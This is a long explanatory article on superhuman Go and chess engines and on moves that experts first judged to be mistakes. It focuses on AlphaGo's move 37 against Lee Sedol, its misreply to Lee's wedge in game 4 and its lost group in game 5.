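# Superhuman game-playing moves that experts first judged to be mistakes

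## How game programs choose moves and what makes a move a mistake

Computer programs now play most of the classic board games better than any person. Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the time, by four games to one. Players call a program that chooses or evaluates moves an engine. An engine's play is superhuman if it beats the best humans over many games, though it can still make bad moves.

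Strong players watching engines have sometimes mistaken a sound move for a blunder. Other moves they judged to be blunders were real errors, and observers occasionally credited a real error with hidden depth. Here, an apparent mistake is a move that expert observers judge to be an error when the engine plays it, whether or not it is one. Telling the sound moves from the bad ones requires some knowledge of how an engine chooses moves and a stricter definition of "mistake" than the everyday one.

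### A little Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The surrounded area is called territory. Black goes first, so White receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out a draw.

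Players describe a stone's position by counting lines from the nearest edge. A stone on the third line tends to secure territory along the side. One on the fourth line secures less territory there but has more influence towards the centre. Players were traditionally taught that placing a stone any higher early in the game risks giving the side to the opponent.

Amateurs climb through the kyu grades and then the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9. Lee held the top rank, 9 dan. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in October 2015, was a 2-dan professional.

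### How AlphaGo picks a move

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) calls AlphaGo's components "fairly standard pieces". *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind put them together.

The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, after which it correctly predicted the human's move 57% of the time. Its output roughly estimates what a good human would play. The team also made a stronger version through self-play, in which the network played against earlier versions of itself. This version won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better inside AlphaGo, presumably because human players consider a wider spread of promising moves.

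The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. The team trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. When they had used many positions from the same game, the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions.

Tree search compares the candidates by running many simulated continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a growing tree of possibilities. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of

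Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier visits. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the new position with the value network and with a rollout, which is a very fast playout to the end of the game. It averages the two results and updates Q for every move along the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

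Search can lead a program to choose a move even when the policy network, which imitates human play, gives that move a low probability. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.40 and move B 0.01. After 99 visits to A, the simplified formula reduces A's bonus to 0.40/100, or 0.004, while B, still unvisited, has a bonus of 0.01. Unless A's average result makes up the difference, the next simulation tries B, and if B does well, more simulations of it follow.

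A game program's search can miss a good move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source engine that adds random noise to its policy probabilities during training to help it discover unexpected moves. Wu noticed that a good move might still get a poor first evaluation and then no further visits, so the training search gives each move it has tried a minimum number of visits.

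Much of AlphaGo's strength comes from search. Silver and colleagues gave the policy network alone an Elo rating of 1,517 and the complete single-machine program a rating of 2,890. On this scale, a 230-point gap gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning.

The search also produces a win rate, the program's own estimate of its chance of winning, and AlphaGo resigns when this falls below 10%. A Go position with a half-point komi is either won or lost for the player to move, if both sides play perfectly. Silver and colleagues would have liked the value network to estimate that result, but they could only train it on the outcomes of games in which AlphaGo's self-play policy moved for both sides. A win rate of 70% is therefore a network's forecast about fallible play.

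### How older chess programs differed

Deep Blue's builders wrote its evaluation by hand, as a formula that scored features such as material and king safety. The program had no policy network to narrow its choices. It looked many moves ahead, applied the formula to the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best option. Alpha-beta pruning avoided most of this work, because once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. Even so, Deep Blue evaluated thousands of times as many positions against Kasparov as AlphaGo did against Fan Hui, according to Silver and colleagues.

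A hand-built formula can only be as good as the chess knowledge behind it. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) identifies that knowledge as the limit on early versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), every strong chess program relied on alpha-beta search and hand-made rules of thumb until 2017. Then DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by self-play from the rules alone, beat Stockfish. Stockfish has since replaced its formula with a small neural network but kept the alpha-beta search.

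This change makes strange moves harder to explain. Deep Blue's programmers could, at least in principle, trace one to a term in the formula or to a particular line of analysis, but a learned network has no such term to inspect.

### Two definitions of a mistake

Chess, Go and checkers involve no dice and hide nothing from the players. Every position in such a game has a fixed result under perfect play, its minimax value. In a finished game this is simply the result. For any earlier position s it follows by working backward:

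v\*(s) = the largest value of −v\*(s′) over all legal moves,

where s′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for one side is bad for the other.

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) define a move as an error only if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. By this definition, a player who takes sixty moves to win a position that could be won in ten has made no error. A player in a lost position cannot make an error either, because the value is already as low as possible.

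Against a fallible opponent, it is natural to define an error as a move that gives a lower chance of winning than another available move, counting any draw as half a win. Anderson and colleagues mention a version of this definition, under the name "speculative play", but do not use it in their own study. They imagine two moves that both lead to a theoretical draw, one of which sets the opponent much harder problems. Neither move is a mistake by the strict definition, but a player who picks the one that is easier for the opponent gives up winning chances.

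The definitions can also contradict each other. Suppose a chess position has two reasonable moves, Quiet and Bold. Quiet holds a draw. Bold loses to one obscure reply and wins against all others, and the opponent finds such replies 30% of the time.

| Move | Result under perfect play | Likely results against this opponent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Draw | 5% wins, 95% draws | 0.525 |
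| Bold | Loss | 70% wins, 30% losses | 0.70 |

Bold is the mistake under the perfect-play definition, while Quiet is the mistake under the other. Against an opponent who always finds the reply, Bold scores nothing and Quiet still scores at least half a point, so Bold is the mistake under both definitions.

Go is a little different because it has no draws. A perfect player in a won position wins every time with any correct move, so no gamble can improve on that. A gamble can be better than a correct move only if the player is fallible too, for instance when the proven win requires forty exact moves that the player might not find. Every Go engine is fallible, so this can happen in practice.

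The open-source project Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0 (2023), gave its chess engine a "contempt" setting that adjusts its estimates of wins, draws and losses to the gap in rating between the two players. The setting proved useful in games where the engine starts without a knight or some other piece. In these games, according to the chess writer Sadler, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and the engine often has to accept an even worse position to create chances. A standard engine would rate several of these moves as mistakes.

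Sometimes it is better to play more cautiously against a weak opponent. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) gives an example from Fog of War chess, a variant that hides part of the board. One tactic wins at least half the time against any opponent and is probably the best move against a perfect one. Against a much weaker player, it is a needless risk because a slower endgame would probably win anyway.

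A chess position that an engine rates as level can still favour one side when people play it. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 openings that Stockfish 18 rates as level, using about 16 million occasions when people reached them online. One side usually did slightly better than expected from the players' ratings, typically by two percentage points, and the same side tended to do better in a separate group of players. Park cannot rule out that this happens because specialists in an opening choose to play it.

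### Three kinds of apparent mistake

An expert may undervalue a sound move. The famous possible example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the chance of anyone playing it as 1 in 10,000. That figure measures how unusual the move is, not how good it is. People seldom play such moves, so experts have less experience to draw on when one looks wrong to them.

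The engine's move may also serve a different aim from the expert's. Go players commonly treat a bigger margin as a sign of better play, but DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo equally for any win. It would therefore choose a move with a 98% chance of winning by one point over a move with a 95% chance of winning by fifteen. In May 2017 it beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that the program "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues attribute AlphaGo's inferior endgame moves to the same win-or-lose reward. Designers can choose a different aim, as Wu did for KataGo by adding a modest reward for points, partly to make the engine more useful to people analysing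 their own games.

If only winning counts, a move that gives up three points but keeps the win is not a mistake under the perfect-play definition. Any slack move can be excused as playing safe, though, so it is necessary to check that the player really had a winning lead and kept it after the move.

Finally, an expert who calls an engine's move a mistake may be right. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues tested KataGo on late Go positions that a separate program could solve exactly. In one position, only one move wins. KataGo's policy network gave that move a probability of 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. When it searched up to 200,000 positions, the engine kept switching among the three losing moves and never settled on the winning one. Its estimated win rate stayed between 30% and 34%, when the correct figure was 100%.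 Anyone who objected to KataGo's choice would have been correct, but could not have shown it from the engine's own estimates.

### Where the right answer comes from

Deciding which kind a particular move is requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on the move, independent of anyone's opinion. Games offer several approximations of this, some much stronger than others.

One way to identify a mistake is by exhaustive proof. Chess programmers build endgame tablebases by working backward from finished games until they have the perfect-play result of every position with a given number of pieces. These tablebases now cover all positions with seven pieces or fewer. Some whole games have also been solved, and *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) distinguishes three senses of the word. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its result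 from the starting position is known, weakly solved when a strategy that achieves that result is also known, and strongly solved when an optimal strategy is known from every legal position. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) describes checkers and Othello as weakly solved. The checkers proof therefore establishes the result of the game but doesn't necessarily grade each move in every position a player might reach.

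Go has nothing like a tablebase, because the board fills up during a game instead of emptying through captures as in chess. The positions never become few enough to list. Exact answers exist for small boards and for certain late endgames that break into independent regions, such as those Haque and colleagues used.

Large-scale rollouts come second, provided a strong player, human or machine, is making the moves. A rollout plays the position out many times after each candidate move and compares the average results. The method best suits games with dice. Its random error can be calculated. For two moves that each win about half the time, the standard error of the difference after n playouts of each is roughly √(0.5/n), so a gap of one percentage point reaches two standard errors only after about 20,000 playouts of each. More playouts don't reduce bias, however. If the program mishandles a type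 of position, the error remains however many games it plays, and Silver and colleagues note that evaluation by rollout in Go is frequently inaccurate.

The evaluation of a much stronger later engine ranks third, though it is the best evidence available for most positions in chess and Go. It is still an estimate with no known margin of error. Anderson and colleagues decline to label human errors by engine because an engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result. The evaluation is more convincing when the new engine is much stronger than the old one, or when engines of different design agree, such as the alpha-beta Stockfish and the AlphaZero-style Lc0, which Park used to cross-check the level openings. Agreement between two Go engines that both learned by self-play is weaker evidence, since they may misjudge the same positions.

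## AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won the first game of the Seoul match and took Black in the second, on 10 March 2016. DeepMind's English commentators were Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, and Chris Garlock, whom the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) lists as a 3-dan amateur. Redmond had found AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui too orthodox for Black, who has to make up the komi and so needs to play fast. The day after the second game, he told the American Go E-Journal that the program had this time played unconventional moves and put Lee under pressure from the start. Move 37 came towards the end of the first hour.

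### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo had already departed from custom twice. Kierulf (2016) notes in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that AlphaGo played move 13 at the top, whereas professionals would have extended on the lower side first. Move 15 was a peep, a stone that threatens to cut through a gap between enemy stones. Players usually save that peep for much later, and never play it before extending along the bottom.

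At move 36 Lee placed a white stone on the right side, at Q11. (Columns are lettered A to T, leaving out I, and rows are numbered 1 to 19 from the bottom.) The computer scientist Ken Regan, who watched live, described the next few minutes in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). Redmond thought the normal reply was P7, which would have supported Black's stones in the lower right and prepared to contest White's side at R8. AlphaGo played P10 instead. The diagram shows only that stone, the white stone it approached and Lee's eventual answer.

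| | O | P | Q | R | S | T (edge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **11** | · | White 38 | White 36 | · | · | · |
| **10** | · | Black 37 | · | · | · | · |
| **9** | · | · | · | · | · | · |

Go players call this a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. It presses the opponent down towards the edge. The opponent gets some secure territory there, while the player who made the hit gains influence, meaning stones that face the centre and will help in later fights.

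The usual shoulder hit goes on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. If the opponent answers by pushing along the third line, each new stone secures the two points between it and the edge. AlphaGo played one line higher, so each stone Lee pushed along the fourth line would secure three. Players object to this because the fourth line encloses much more of the board. A wall around the whole board on the third line would take in 192 of the 361 points, including the wall itself, and leave 169 in the middle, which is a fairly even split. A wall on the fourth line would take in 240 and leave 121.

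No real game looks like that, and the principle only generalises about local exchanges, but it reflects a broader habit. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) discuss a different game in which AlphaGo made White's stones more solid to improve its own prospects elsewhere. They explain that players tend to avoid such exchanges because the loss is definite and the gain uncertain. Regan's first impression was that P10 was a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side by playing Q10.

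### What the experts said, and when

According to Regan, Redmond first thought that someone had transmitted the move wrongly. Another viewer describes him placing the stone on the demonstration board and then moving it because he assumed the operator had clicked on the wrong point.

The best-known comment from the broadcast is "I thought it was a mistake", which many later accounts attribute to Redmond. A reporter who covered the match in Seoul attributed it to the second English commentator, which would make it Garlock's. According to the reporter, the first commentator, whom he called a very talented player, said only that the move was very surprising. The recorded commentary also appears in the documentary film *AlphaGo*, but Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the film, runs the two remarks together without naming the speakers, so the attribution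 remains uncertain. This matters less because Regan's account of Redmond's reaction, which doesn't depend on the quotation, is also evidence that a top professional doubted the move.

The commentators soon became less sure. In the film, one speaker calls the shoulder hit an original move and another says they don't know whether it is good or bad. Some people thought the move must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*.

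Fan Hui was at the match as an adviser to DeepMind. In the film he recalls his shock and says people would never play such a move "because it's bad. It's just bad. We don't know why." He told a reporter after the game that the shock lasted about ten seconds. Then he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he called the move beautiful. Fan had been playing against AlphaGo for five months, so he had more reason than anyone else present to give it the benefit of the doubt. He also already knew that AlphaGo had won when he described those ten seconds.

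Accounts of Lee's reaction conflict. Regan and the press reported that he left the room in response to the move. In the film, however, Fan says that Lee had already gone out to smoke when AlphaGo played it, and the commentators wait to see his face when he returns. If Fan is right, Lee's absence is not evidence of what he thought of the move.

Lee would normally have taken a minute or two over a move like this. He took more than 12 minutes according to the film, nearly 15 according to press reports, and more than 15 of his remaining 95 according to Regan. The smoking break may explain the difference, since Lee's clock would have been running before he sat down. He then played P11, which blocked Black's path towards the top of the board, and left Q10 alone.

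Lee later said, according to Google DeepMind, that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but move 37 persuaded him that it was creative.

The harshest reported judgement is second-hand. On the day of the game, a Go forum user wrote in emeraldemon's thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that he had seen comments elsewhere about Gu Li, a 9-dan, and other Chinese professionals laughing at one of AlphaGo's moves and rating it as the work of a 4- or 5-dan professional. The user wasn't sure that the move was the shoulder hit. Another user replied that Gu and his colleagues might have to re-evaluate their criticism.

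Gu and another 9-dan, Zhou Ruiyang, later joined Fan to analyse the whole match for DeepMind. Garlock (2016) reported the result that September in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*.

One contributor to the forum thread doubted that the move was so alien. Takemiya, a 9-dan known for building huge central areas, used to play even higher, on the sixth line, and let his opponents take territory on the fourth. The contributor guessed that Takemiya would approve of P10. This is a guess about one player, but it suggests that professionals had allowed exceptions to the principle before AlphaGo.

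### One in ten thousand

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in the film that almost all the commentators thought no human would have chosen the move. He checked AlphaGo's own figures and found that it put the probability of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the figure most often cited for the move.

That figure came from the policy network, the part of AlphaGo that learned to imitate strong players, and does not measure AlphaGo's chance of winning. DeepMind's website loosely describes it as the chance of the move "being used", which a reader could take to mean the chance that AlphaGo would play it. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan more precisely calls it the chance of a player selecting the move.

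The probability is very low even for a bad-looking move. With 36 stones played, about 325 points were still open, so a player choosing at random would pick P10 about once in 325 tries. The network estimated that a human was about thirty times less likely than that to play there, because it had learned that strong players avoid the point.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is a model's estimate, and nobody checked it by counting ten thousand comparable positions. The network was trained on games from an online server, so it estimated what good players there would do, which may differ from what a professional would do with an hour to think. DeepMind gives the same probability for the move Lee himself played to turn game 4.

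### How the search found it

A move with such a low probability gets little attention at first. In the simplified formula used earlier, P10 had a search bonus of 0.0001 before its first visit. A favourite with a probability of 0.40 has to receive 3,999 visits before its own bonus drops that low:

0.40 / (1 + 3,999) = 0.0001.

If the moves look equally good otherwise, the search therefore tries P10 only after thousands of simulations, or sooner if the favourites start to do badly. Redmond had heard much the same from the programmers. He told the American Go E-Journal that the move was "on the edge of AlphaGo's search" and became the program's choice once AlphaGo had analysed the variations. He added that he still didn't really understand the mechanics.

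From the first visit onwards, P10's bonus would have helped it very little. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, and P10 could get the most only if its average result stayed far enough above those of better-known moves to outweigh their larger bonuses. The choice therefore shows that AlphaGo evaluated the resulting positions as clearly favourable.

Because the value network had learned from self-play, it could rate a position highly even if human players would never have entered it. AlphaGo needed both the search and these evaluations to play move 37, since the policy network alone would almost never have chosen it and the search would have dropped it if the evaluations had been low.

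This explains how AlphaGo came to evaluate moves differently from the players it had learned from, but it doesn't prove that the program's evaluations were correct. The same process could have led it to a bad move.

### What stronger engines make of the move

A better check comes from KataGo, the open-source engine described earlier, which the Go analysis site AI Sensei ran over the whole game in December 2019. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would first have made one other exchange, a move and its answer, and then played the same shoulder hit. If AlphaGo made any mistake, it was a small one of timing.

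KataGo's main developer has since reported that a recent version of KataGo's policy network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. The engine's evaluation of the position hardly changes through that move and the next two or three. By this account, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good.

KataGo's 25% and AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 are compatible because they measure different things. AlphaGo's network estimated how likely a person was to play the move. KataGo's network, trained on its own games, estimates how likely its search is to prefer the move. AlphaGo therefore needed search to find the shoulder hit, while KataGo's network suggests it before any search.

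An engine's estimate already assumes good play, so a good move should leave it steady. A blunder at P10 would have lowered Black's estimated chances. Comparing P10 with the best alternative would show whether the move was also important. A large gap between the two would mean that Black needed to play P10, but the developer's account implies that the gap was small.

KataGo's favorable evaluation is still an estimate, and the two self-taught engines could make the same mistake. But the developer describes such engines as exceptionally good at weighing many plausible moves in a quiet position and weakest at long, exact tactical sequences, and notes that no critical tactics depend on the shoulder hit. KataGo's evaluation is therefore more trustworthy here than it would be in a fight to capture a large group.

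On this evidence, the people who called the move an error were wrong. Judging by the published reactions, few of them held that view for long. Fan said he gave it up in seconds, and the commentators moved from disbelief to uncertainty during the broadcast. By the next day, Redmond was calling AlphaGo's whole game exquisite.

Why they changed their minds is less clear. Fan pointed to the way the stones worked together, but for most people the obvious new evidence was AlphaGo's win, which does not prove that any single move was good. Even DeepMind relied on the experts' judgment. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Demis Hassabis was pleased that AlphaGo had played surprising and beautiful moves "according to the commentators".

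### Did the move decide the game?

Within a few years, early doubts about the move had given way to high praise. In a 2019 Google Arts & Culture exhibition text, Hassabis called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win. Hassabis (2026) called it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, published in March of that year on the tenth anniversary of the match. He wrote that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win, a display of "incredible foresight". "Move 37" has become a general term. Hassabis uses it for a later DeepMind system's discovery of a new way to multiply matrices, and other writers use it for any effective idea that a person would not have had.

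Under perfect play, even the best move in Go only preserves the result that the position already has. Move 37 could therefore have kept a win for Black, but it could not have turned a losing position into a win without a later mistake by Lee. Calling the move "decisive" must mean something weaker, for example that other moves would have lost a winning position or that the move caused Lee special difficulty.

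KataGo's evaluation and accounts from the time are evidence against the idea that other moves would have lost. Regan wrote that P10 "did not win the game", citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when AlphaGo subtly built up an advantage after a few slack moves by Lee. Hassabis said on the day that AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point of the 211-move game.

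Lee, however, said at the press conference that he had not felt he was leading at any point in the game. If he was right, move 37 can't have been the turning point. The professionals watching couldn't tell who was ahead even when AlphaGo estimated that it had a high chance of winning, so their impressions are weak evidence either way. Regan asked at the time how anyone could check the human commentators' opinions except by consulting AlphaGo.

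The stone's later usefulness is also weak evidence of foresight, because AlphaGo placed 87 more stones after move 37, all with the black stone already on P10. A strong player makes use of whatever is on the board, so a stone in the open centre-right would probably have become useful at some point in the next hundred moves, and a different stone might have become useful in a different way. During game 1, a member of the DeepMind team explained that the longest lines in AlphaGo's search typically ran 50 or 60 moves ahead, so the program can't have planned the stone's role a hundred moves later by searching that far ahead. At most, its evaluation favoured the general kind of position in which such a stone tends to help.

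There is a better case that the move hurt Lee. Regan thought it was a blow in human terms, even though it did not win the game. Lee spent a large part of his remaining time on the reply. In the last quarter of the game he was down to one minute per move and seemed to stumble for lack of time. An extra quarter of an hour might have helped, though nobody can show that it would have changed the result. An equally strange bad move could have taken him just as long to answer.

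Hassabis also used the word "decisive" in an argument about creativity. He wrote for the exhibition that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a move is creative only if it is also effective. That standard seems reasonable, and move 37 can meet it even if it didn't decide the game. The move was very unusual for its time, and a stronger engine rates it among the best available. There is much better evidence that it was unusual and strong than that it won the game.

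### Can anyone explain it?

Several people have tried to explain the point of the move. In the film, Fan describes the earlier black stones as suddenly connected, "like a network". In Kierulf's reading, the shoulder hit justified the early peep at move 15, together with another stone AlphaGo added at move 29, and Black ended up with 10 points of territory in that area. Regan pointed to the stone's influence towards the centre and the top. He also observed that by the endgame, Lee's border on the right side was two rows further back than an undisturbed wall would have been.

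These explanations make the move easier to appreciate, and parts of them are easy to check, such as the count of 10 points. But that count comes from the end of the game, after both players had made dozens of further choices, and Lee might have prevented that result. The explanations also don't show why P10 was worth playing in this position when the same shape would be a poor exchange in many others. A useful explanation would help players tell those cases apart in advance.

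KataGo's developer doubts that such an explanation exists in any practical form. The sequences that follow the shoulder hit are fairly simple, and a professional can see the shapes they lead to, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, given everything else on the board. The developer attributes that judgment to intuition, which an engine develops from an enormous number of games, and suspects that a verbal account would mostly satisfy curiosity without conveying the real reason. On this view, the move is of the same kind as the surprising moves of top professionals, who also choose some moves by feel and would struggle to justify them to an amateur.

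Baker and Fan come close to conceding the same thing when they write that influence cannot be measured exactly and credit AlphaGo's value network with weighing all the stones on the board at once. This explanation identifies the part of the program that made the judgement but gives players no rule to apply in their next game. Fan had also been unable to explain why he was at first certain that the move was bad.

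## AlphaGo's errors in games 4 and 5

AlphaGo also won game 3, which settled the match before game 4 on 13 March 2016. In game 4, AlphaGo played Black. Lee took territory early and left the centre to AlphaGo, planning to invade it later. According to Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Redmond thought Lee had been trying this strategy without success since game 2. It worked in game 4 because AlphaGo answered one move badly.

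### Move 78 and the reply

Lee played move 78 at L11, a wedge between two black stones. The diagram below shows the middle of the board after AlphaGo's reply at K10. It follows the diagram by apetresc (2016) in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread from the day of the game.

| | J | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | · | · | · | Black | Black |
| **11** | · | Black | White 78 | Black | White |
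| **10** | · | Black 79 | · | · | White |
| **9** | White | · | Black | · | White |

AlphaGo could have played L10 instead, directly below the wedge. That would have threatened to capture Lee's stone by leaving it with one empty neighbouring point, L12. After K10, White's centre stones eventually broke out. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

AlphaGo played several baffling moves, and commentators at first wondered whether they were mistakes or unusual strategies that would help it later, as The Verge Today reported. Their doubt was reasonable because AlphaGo had won three games in a row, and its shoulder hit three days earlier had looked just as wrong.

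Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the mistake was at move 79, but that AlphaGo only realised it at about move 87. By "realisation" he meant the output of the value network, which according to NPR (2016) "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". AlphaGo's estimated win rate therefore stayed high for about eight moves after the mistake.

An essay from the Future of Life Institute recommends understanding AlphaGo's moves through the winning position they lead to rather than through familiar goals such as territory. This approach is sensible for a program that usually wins, but it would have led an observer to look for a purpose that K10 did not have.

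AlphaGo misjudged the position at K10 when it calculated that it was ahead, but some of its strangest moves came after its win rate fell and need a different explanation. Mile Gu, a university researcher quoted by 9to5Google, pointed out that a losing program calculates a low chance of winning after every reasonable move, so it plays moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent replies at exactly the right point. This gamble makes sense if that point is hard to find, but if a professional sees it at once, the program has only made its position worse. apetresc wrote that AlphaGo "basically melted down" and used up the latent possibilities it still had in the area.

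### How a program can be wrong and confident

A loss does not prove that a program's 70% win estimate was wrong, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions should fail three times in ten. But Go has no dice or hidden cards, so whatever made K10 a bad move could already be found at move 79, and AlphaGo's search missed it.

AlphaGo had probably done little analysis of the wedge before Lee played it, because its policy network had given the move almost no chance. A tree search can reuse its analysis from one turn to the next, so it often starts with thousands of simulations of an expected reply but almost none of a very unlikely one. In a chart of thinking times posted to the forum thread, AlphaGo spent about a minute on move 79, as usual, and longer on move 87.

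Averaging can also hide a refutation. Suppose that K10 loses to one precise sequence, and that the search runs 1,000 simulations after it. In 950 of them White chooses something else, and Black's average estimate is 72%. The other 50 enter the right sequence and average 20%. The overall figure is

0.95 × 72% + 0.05 × 20% = 69.4%,

although Black is lost. More simulations would normally correct this, since the search gradually concentrates on White's best reply. That correction depends on the value network recognising that the sequence is good for White. If the network rates those positions at 70% too, further simulations repeat the error, and the estimate stays high until the damage is only a few moves away.

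The forum contributor who posted the chart doubted that thinking longer at move 79 would have helped AlphaGo, and a later experiment supports this. In 2018 another forum user gave the position to Leela Zero, an open-source engine that learned Go by self-play. After a million simulations, it still answered the wedge as AlphaGo had.

DeepMind knew about the weakness before the match. David Silver said in a later interview that in roughly one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a gap in its knowledge that could last for tens of moves. He had predicted a 4–1 result for this reason. If delusions occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one delusion in five games was 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. No one could tell from AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances alone that a delusion had begun, because the same faulty evaluation produced that estimate.

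The team spent the day after game 4 looking for a programming fault. They found none, according to *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025). As far as they could tell, the program had worked as designed.

### Was Lee's move brilliant?

Many experts who at first underrated AlphaGo's shoulder hit seem to have overrated Lee's wedge. On the day of the game, Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win, as quoted in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Garlock reports that by the next day Redmond had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that the move "didn't actually work".

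The problem with Lee's wedge was Black's reply at L10. During the live broadcast, Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan commentating for the American Go Association, found nothing good for White after it. Cho Hyeyeon, another 9-dan, also concluded that the wedge failed. An Younggil, an 8-dan who had praised the wedge, said he had not seen L10 while watching. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, checked the streams on which Gu and Ke Jie had supposedly found good continuations for Lee and reported that neither had covered L10 there. At least some of the praise therefore came from people who had not considered Black's best reply.

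Nobody proved that L10 wins. In one variation posted in the thread, White reduces Black's territory at the top and gains about 15 points on the right, and the analyst who worked it out thought the game would still have been close. But professional opinion clearly leaned towards L10 winning.

Later engines mostly agree that Black was ahead. Leela Zero gave Black more than an 80% chance of winning before White's wedge at L11, a move it never seriously examined, even in some five million simulations. The move may be bad, but Leela Zero may also have overlooked it. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (luigi, 2018) points out that the engine missed L10 as well. Better evidence comes from KataGo, which would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020).

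The Leela Zero experiment also raises a doubt about Hassabis's account. When the user let the engine play both sides from the wedge onwards, Black followed AlphaGo's moves until move 83, then chose a different point and won. Perhaps Black could still have recovered from the mistake at K10, and AlphaGo lost the game a few moves later. This isn't conclusive, because it was only one game and an engine with the same blind spot played both sides.

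Lee was modest about the move. He said at the press conference that he had looked for an alternative and found none, and that the praise puzzled him. In 2019 he called his play "tricky" and attributed the win to a bug in the program's response, according to AFP. He added that Fine Art, a Chinese engine, still had the same bug (Neowin, *One of the biggest Go players retires*).

If Black was already winning, no choice Lee made at move 78 could be a mistake by the perfect-play definition. His sensible choice was the move most likely to make AlphaGo err, and by that standard the wedge deserves most of its reputation. It was a fine practical move in a lost position, but not the unanswerable move some commentators thought it was.

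### The lost group in game 5

Lee asked to play Black in game 5, although he had told reporters after winning game 4 that he believed AlphaGo was weaker as Black (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). He had already won with White and wanted to show he could do it with Black (Fan, 2016, *Game 5*).

Fan's commentary, which draws on AlphaGo's data, describes a fight that began when AlphaGo cut through Lee's position at move 48. The cut was more severe because an earlier push by Lee had used up one of his liberties, the empty points next to a group that keep it from capture. With move 49, Lee began trying to capture all of AlphaGo's stones in the area. AlphaGo's move 50 left Lee's surrounding stones with several weaknesses. Fan writes that the game would be over immediately if AlphaGo's group escaped.

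Fan praises AlphaGo's move order at 54, and after moves 56 and 57 many live commentators saw that Lee, playing Black, was in trouble. AlphaGo needed to connect. If Lee had then tried to kill the group directly, AlphaGo would have captured black stones on the side, and Lee's strongest resistance would also have failed. Instead, AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for Lee's 59, and its group died.

The experts even disagreed about which move was wrong. Redmond thought move 48 was the mistake and compared it with the error in game 4. According to Fan, move 48 was a strong cut, and the group died because of move 58.

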